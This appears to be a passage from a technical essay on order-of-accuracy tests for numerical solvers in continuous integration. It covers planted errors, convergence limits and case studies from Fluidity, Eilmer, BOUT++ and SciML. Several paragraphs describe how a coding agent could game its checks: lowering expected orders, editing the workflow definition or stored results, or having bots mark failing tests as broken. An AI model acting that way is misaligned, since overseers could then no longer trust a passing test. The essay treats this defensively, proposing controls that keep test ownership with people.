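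Even a well-chosen list of planted errors may not expose a misreading of the request. In the earlier example, the agent read the request as "some implicit method", delivered backward Euler and tested for order 1. This time the test accepts observed orders between 0.9 and 1.1, and the tester plants three errors in the program. One drops the term −u, one replaces it with −0.9u, and one always returns 0.3679. The observed orders are 0, 0.22 and 0, so the test rejects all three and gets a perfect score. It still accepts the wrong method, because the planted errors were chosen to differ from the agent's program rather than from the user's request.

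The remedy is to put the requested method into the program and check whether it passes the test suite. Here the requested method, Crank–Nicolson, has an observed order of 2.00 and fails the test, which shows that the test does not match the request. Hamdi and colleagues' scoring rule for model-written tests likewise required a correct program to pass each test.

This also works for a missing term. Suppose the agent leaves k′u_x out of both its rod solver and the formula for the source. If someone then restores the term in the solver, the steady temperature at x = 0.2 differs from the test's expected value by about 10 per cent, and the suite rejects the corrected program.

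The tester needs a correct program in which to plant errors, but it can be much smaller than the agent's. A Crank–Nicolson solver for u′ = −u takes only a few lines, and established software can supply a correct solver for many harder equations. Whoever writes or chooses the program must work from the user's own words, as with a hidden test.

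## Order checks in continuous integration

A trial with planted errors shows what a test suite could catch that day, but the solver keeps changing afterwards. An agent might replace Crank–Nicolson with backward Euler months later while fixing something else. A continuous integration (CI) service runs a project's tests automatically on each proposed change, so if one of the tests measures the order of accuracy, a change that lowers the order will fail it.

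### Projects that test every change

Some scientific codes had order checks in continuous integration long before coding agents existed. *Automated continuous verification for numerical simulation* (Farrell, Piggott and colleagues, 2011) describes the testing system for Fluidity, a fluid dynamics program whose uses include ocean modelling. Several dozen scientists made about 15 changes to Fluidity on an average working day. After each change, the system rebuilt the program with different compilers, in single and double precision, and ran more than 300 tests. Over 40 of these used manufactured solutions to check that the program still converged at the expected order.

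Another test simulates fluid in a box with a sliding lid. It requires second-order convergence and fails if the errors grow from one version to the next. The error check can catch a change that keeps the order but loses accuracy, such as replacing Crank–Nicolson with BDF2, which roughly quadruples the error on the decay equation.

Farrell and colleagues report "dramatic improvements in code quality and programmer efficiency", but do not count the errors that the tests caught. *Eilmer* (2022), which describes a code for hypersonic flow, does count test failures. The code's test system runs 56 small simulations on every published change, which takes about 45 minutes. From late 2020 to early 2022, it recorded 509 successful runs, 16 build problems and 40 test failures. Many of the problems came from compiler changes and quirks of particular machines, so the 40 failures are not a count of mistakes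 in the numerical method.

*Quokka* (2021) describes an astrophysics code that checks 20 problems against exact solutions on each change, and reports that these checks prevented several bugs. *Verificarlo CI* (2024) presents a tool that automatically tests numerical accuracy. Two European research centres have used it to detect losses of accuracy and find the changes responsible. These accounts are good evidence that automatic tests find regressions (faults that a change introduces into working code), but they do not show how many of those faults only an order check would have found.

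In *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Dudson, Madsen and colleagues (2016) measured the order of four time-stepping methods in the plasma code BOUT++. Three had the expected order. The fourth converged at second order instead of the expected third, most likely because it needs values from two earlier steps and the program created these with Euler's method, which is only first order. An agent that saw this result might change the expected order to 2, and the test would then pass without the starting values being fixed.

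Eilmer's system compares each run with values from a known good result, which a new solver does not yet have. Even the first version of a solver can fail an order check, because the expected order comes from the user's request.

### A complete check

Suppose the user wants the heat equation on a rod of length 1 with constant conductivity, solved with Crank–Nicolson and central differences. A complete order check could specify the following:

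1. **Reference answers.** A person derives the source terms and boundary values from the request, without using the program.
2. **Time study.** The mesh stays fixed, the exact solution is x²e^(−t), and the solver runs with 10, 20 and 40 time steps.
3. **Mesh study.** The time step stays fixed, the exact solution is (1 + t) sin(2x + 0.5), and the solver runs with 10, 20 and 40 mesh intervals.
4. **Solver settings.** The time steps within each run are equal, and any iterative calculation continues until its error is at most a hundredth of the smallest discretisation error.
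5. **Pass condition.** The observed order on the finest pair of runs lies within fixed limits on both sides of 2, and the errors are no larger than a correct program's. A crash or an order of NaN counts as a failure.

The two exact solutions separate the time error from the mesh error. MOOSE's *Method of Manufactured Solutions (MMS)*, a guide for users of an open-source finite element framework, explains that the mesh in a time study should represent the solution exactly in space, so that only the time error remains. In a mesh study, the time stepping should be exact instead. Central differences give the exact second derivative of x², which suits the time study. Crank–Nicolson adds no time error when the solution changes at a constant rate, so the factor 1 + t, which made an earlier test useless for identifying the method, helps in the mesh study.

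A solution can be too simple in space as well. Suppose an agent converts backward Euler to Crank–Nicolson but changes only half of the formula. The program averages the source over the old and new times but still evaluates u_xx at the new time alone. These are the orders at the middle of a rod with just two mesh intervals, at t = 1:

| Program | Exact solution xe^(−t) | Exact solution x²e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|
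| Crank–Nicolson | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| Backward Euler | 1.02, 1.01 | 1.02, 1.01 |
| Half-converted program | 2.04, 2.02 | 1.04, 1.02 |

With u = xe^(−t), u_xx is always zero, so the time at which the program evaluates it doesn't matter, and the half-converted program passes. With u = x²e^(−t), the same program is clearly first order. The time study in MOOSE's guide uses t³xy, whose second derivatives in x and y are also zero, so it would miss the same mistake.

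### Setting the limits

The limits have to accept the requested method and reject its likely substitutes at the step sizes that the check uses. On coarse steps this may be impossible. These are the observed orders for a faster decay, u′ = −10u, at t = 1:

| Steps compared | Crank–Nicolson | Backward Euler |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 1.69 | 1.87 |
| 20 and 40 | 1.93 | 1.54 |
| 40 and 80 | 1.98 | 1.30 |

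With limits of 1.8 and 2.2 on the observed order, a test using the coarsest pair would wrongly reject Crank–Nicolson and accept backward Euler, while a test using the finest pair would classify both correctly. The trend also helps distinguish them, because the difference between Crank–Nicolson's observed order and 2 shrinks about fourfold with each halving, while backward Euler's order moves steadily away from 2.

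The same distortion appears in a real code. Farrell and colleagues tested a first-order scheme in Fluidity on five meshes and measured orders of 2.42, 2.00, 1.43 and 0.97. They call this the expected order "or better", which is reasonable if the user wants first order. But if the user had asked for a second-order scheme and the check had stopped after three meshes, the finest pair would have given an order of 2.00 and the first-order scheme would have passed.

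Limits can also be too narrow. A second-order scheme in the same test gave orders of 2.03, 1.91, 2.08 and 2.12. With limits of 1.9 and 2.1, it would have failed on the finest pair of meshes, but all four values fall between 1.8 and 2.2. Some scatter is normal on irregular meshes like Fluidity's, because a finer mesh is not an exact copy of the coarser one at half the size.

The limits are therefore best set by experiment before the agent's program runs. A person runs a small, trusted implementation of the requested method at the chosen resolutions, then a version with the simpler method deliberately substituted. If no limits separate the two by a clear margin, the check needs finer steps or a solution that changes more slowly.

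Very fine steps cause the opposite problem. *OpenSBLI* (2016), which presents a program that generates flow solvers, tests schemes up to twelfth order. Its twelfth-order convergence plot contains an anomaly, probably because the error had reached the limit of machine precision. Halving the spacing divides a twelfth-order error by 4,096. An error of 0.001 falls to about 10⁻¹⁴ after three halvings, and a fourth would take it below the rounding error of ordinary double-precision arithmetic, so a check on such a method has only a few useful grids.

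Stopping an iterative calculation early distorts the order in a similar way. Suppose a second-order method has errors of 4E and E on the two finest meshes, and early stopping adds 0.1E to both. The ratio is then 4.1/1.1, which gives an order of 1.90. If early stopping subtracts 0.1E instead, the order is 2.12. If the change is only 0.01E, the hundredth that Roy recommends, the order stays between 1.98 and 2.02.

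The stopping rule can also change a simulation's results. *Experiences with Automated Build and Test for Geodynamics Simulation Codes* (2013) describes a change of three or four lines that made CitcomS, a program for convection in a spherical shell, iterate for longer. The developers expected almost no effect. The rising plumes looked similar early in the simulation but clearly different later, and nobody could tell which result was valid. The usual summary numbers, such as the heat flow at the boundary, barely differed. An order check that sets its own strict stopping rule would miss a change to the program's default, so at least one test should run with the default settings.

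Many solvers adjust their time steps to meet an error tolerance, and Dudson and colleagues say this makes them difficult to test with manufactured solutions. They assumed that the adaptive methods in an outside library were correct and used them with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁸ for their other tests. If the user has asked for a particular time-stepping formula, the check should turn off adaptation and measure the formula's order at fixed steps.

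### The cost, and what to leave for the night

Halving the mesh spacing in three dimensions gives eight times as many points, and halving the time step doubles the number of steps. Each level of refinement therefore takes about 16 times as much work as the one before. Three levels cost

1 + 16 + 256 = 273

times as much as the coarsest run. If that run takes 10 seconds, the check takes about 45 minutes, and a fourth level would extend it to 12 hours. For an explicit method whose time step must shrink like h², the factor per level is 32 and the total for three levels is 1,057.

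Separate studies are clearer and take less computation. Refining only the mesh takes the computation of 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 coarse runs, and refining only the time step takes that of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. The total of 80 is less than a third of the 273 needed to refine both together. This works because the exact solutions above remove the other source of error in each study, so the mesh study doesn't need tiny time steps and the time study doesn't need a fine mesh.

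The time study is also the part most likely to reveal that a solver uses backward Euler. It takes only 70 time steps in total on the two-interval rod, so no project needs to leave it out of the checks run on each change to save money.

Larger checks can run later. Dudson and colleagues report that tests of individual BOUT++ components run in minutes on a desktop computer, while tests of complete models take hours on a supercomputer. A failed component test also gives a better indication of where the mistake is. Complete models are still worth testing, because some mistakes appear only when the components work together.

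*FLEXI* (2019) describes a flow code that divides its tests in this way. Each new change triggers quick tests, such as checking that the program compiles and preserves a uniform flow. Daily and weekly runs cover most combinations of the program's options, and the weekly runs add realistic cases such as the flow around an airfoil. The project's testing tool can calculate convergence rates from successive runs and compare them with expected values. The Fluidity project runs its short tests on dedicated workstations and sends long ones to a computing cluster.

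A nightly check can show that something broke during the day but not which change caused it. To find that change, developers can test the version halfway through the day's changes and keep halving the remaining range. This takes at most four extra runs for 15 changes, and eight or nine for the hundreds that Rackauckas's automated account can propose in a day. If each run lasts 12 hours, eight or nine runs take about four days of computing, during which the agent continues to build on the faulty version. A project that accepts many changes from agents therefore has more reason to find a small test for each important property and run it on every change.

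### When an agent proposes the changes

The records from Fluidity, Eilmer and Quokka concern code that people developed, so they do not measure how well order checks catch an agent's mistakes. The calculations above still apply, because backward Euler has order 1 regardless of who implements it. However, an agent that can edit the check can make it pass without fixing the solver.

Someone other than the agent should therefore control the test files, the limits and the workflow definition, which specifies what the CI service runs. The workflow definition is easy to overlook, but many services read it from the proposed change itself, so an agent can alter which tests are run on its own change. It is safer to take only the solver's source from the agent and everything else from a copy that the agent cannot edit. Services such as GitHub can also require a named person's approval for changes to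 particular files, but the agent must not work under that person's account.

Stored results also act as limits on what passes. The tests listed in MOOSE's guide check that the convergence script produces a plot and that its data match stored files. The plot's legend shows the slope, but no listed test compares it with a required value. Anyone who replaces the stored files therefore changes the pass condition without editing a visible threshold.

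When an agent proposes changing a tolerance, a person should review the change as a separate request so that it isn't lost among several hundred other lines. The request should give the old and new limits, the observed orders at every resolution and a reason that does not depend on the program's output. The CI service can also rerun the planted errors with the new limits. If the agent proposes lowering the minimum order from 1.9 to 0.9, for example, the rerun will show the reviewer that the planted backward Euler scheme now passes.

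*Best practices for testing numerical results that are unstable across package versions*, a discussion on the Julia language forum, shows how hard these decisions can be. An automated account, ChrisRackauckas-Claude, had changed how quickly SciML's solvers may enlarge their time step after the first step. Results then shifted in Trixi.jl, a simulation package that uses the solvers. One participant objected that a bot had adjusted test tolerances, and that SciML had accepted its changes although the "CI passes" box was not ticked. The reply was that the reason for the new tolerance was obvious and well explained, and that the bot never ticks the box because it writes the proposal before CI runs.

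A later reply in the same discussion compared the old and new solver versions on one of Trixi.jl's tests. At the test's tolerance, the measured quantity was 0.02875 with the old version and 0.02922 with the new one. With much stricter solver tolerances, both versions gave 0.02838. The test required agreement to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The comparison supports the view that the test was too strict and the solver was sound, but it came after users had complained. It would have been more useful to a reviewer before the change was merged. SciML's side also offered to keep the new behaviour off by default until the next major version.

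The argument was also about how closely SciML's solver DP8 should match the Fortran program dopri8. The defender of the change wrote that SciML had never guaranteed exactly the same time stepping, and agreed that a better test was possible. An order check at fixed steps could have avoided part of this dispute, because it tests the underlying formula. The new rule for enlarging steps does not affect that formula, so the check's limits would not have had to change.

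A project must accept only the version that CI tested. In Hamdi and colleagues' experiment, 15 wrong programs contained changes that the agent made after its last test. A shared project can also end up with an untested version when nobody makes late edits. Suppose one agent changes the rod solver to expect conductivity values halfway between mesh points, while another adds a rod that supplies them at the mesh points. Each change passes the tests alone, but together they shift the conductivity by half an interval, which reduces the mesh order from 2 to 1. The CI service should therefore combine each change with the latest accepted version, test the result and accept exactly what it tested.

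Tests and ordinary simulations should use the same program. In BOUT++, manufactured solutions are switched on through the input file, so in most cases one compiled program can run both.

### Keeping the build green

SciML uses maintenance bots to keep CI passing across more than 200 packages. Its 13 kinds of bot look for bugs, slow code, outdated documentation and similar problems, and up to 48 agents can run at once.

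When tests fail, a bot called CI Health Check first tries to fix the cause, for example by correcting the code or limiting the version of another package. If it can't, it marks the test as broken or sets it to be skipped under certain conditions, then files a bug report with the diagnosis. CI then passes, and the project can accept changes again. Another bot, Issue Solver, later attempts a more thorough repair and removes the mark if it succeeds.

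SciML adopted this policy because its packages' tests often fail through faults in other people's software. Newcomers cannot tell whether their own change caused a failure, and maintainers have to read the logs to find out. When a project's tests are always failing, people also learn to ignore failures. With the bots, a failure should mean that the new change broke something, which helps a mathematician who contributes twice a year.

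When a bot can mark tests as broken, a green result no longer means that every test passes. Suppose a bot marks an order test as broken because the order has drifted to 1.85, just below the required 1.9. In Julia, a marked test still runs, and it raises an error if it unexpectedly passes. But if a later change substitutes backward Euler and the order drops to 1.0, the test still fails, so the result stays green. A skipped test gives even less information because it does not run at all. The bug report remains, but it describes the earlier, smaller problem. SciML's description of the system omits how many tests its bots have marked and how long the marks last.

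The CI service can show contributors which failures are new, without anyone marking a test as broken, by comparing each change with the latest result for the accepted version. For order tests it should compare the measured orders, so that a fall from 1.85 to 1.0 is reported as a new failure. Fluidity also has tests that issue a warning instead of a failure, which its developers typically use when results have changed without necessarily being wrong. An order below the requested one should not be reduced to a warning, and only the person who owns the limits should be able to mark such a test as broken.
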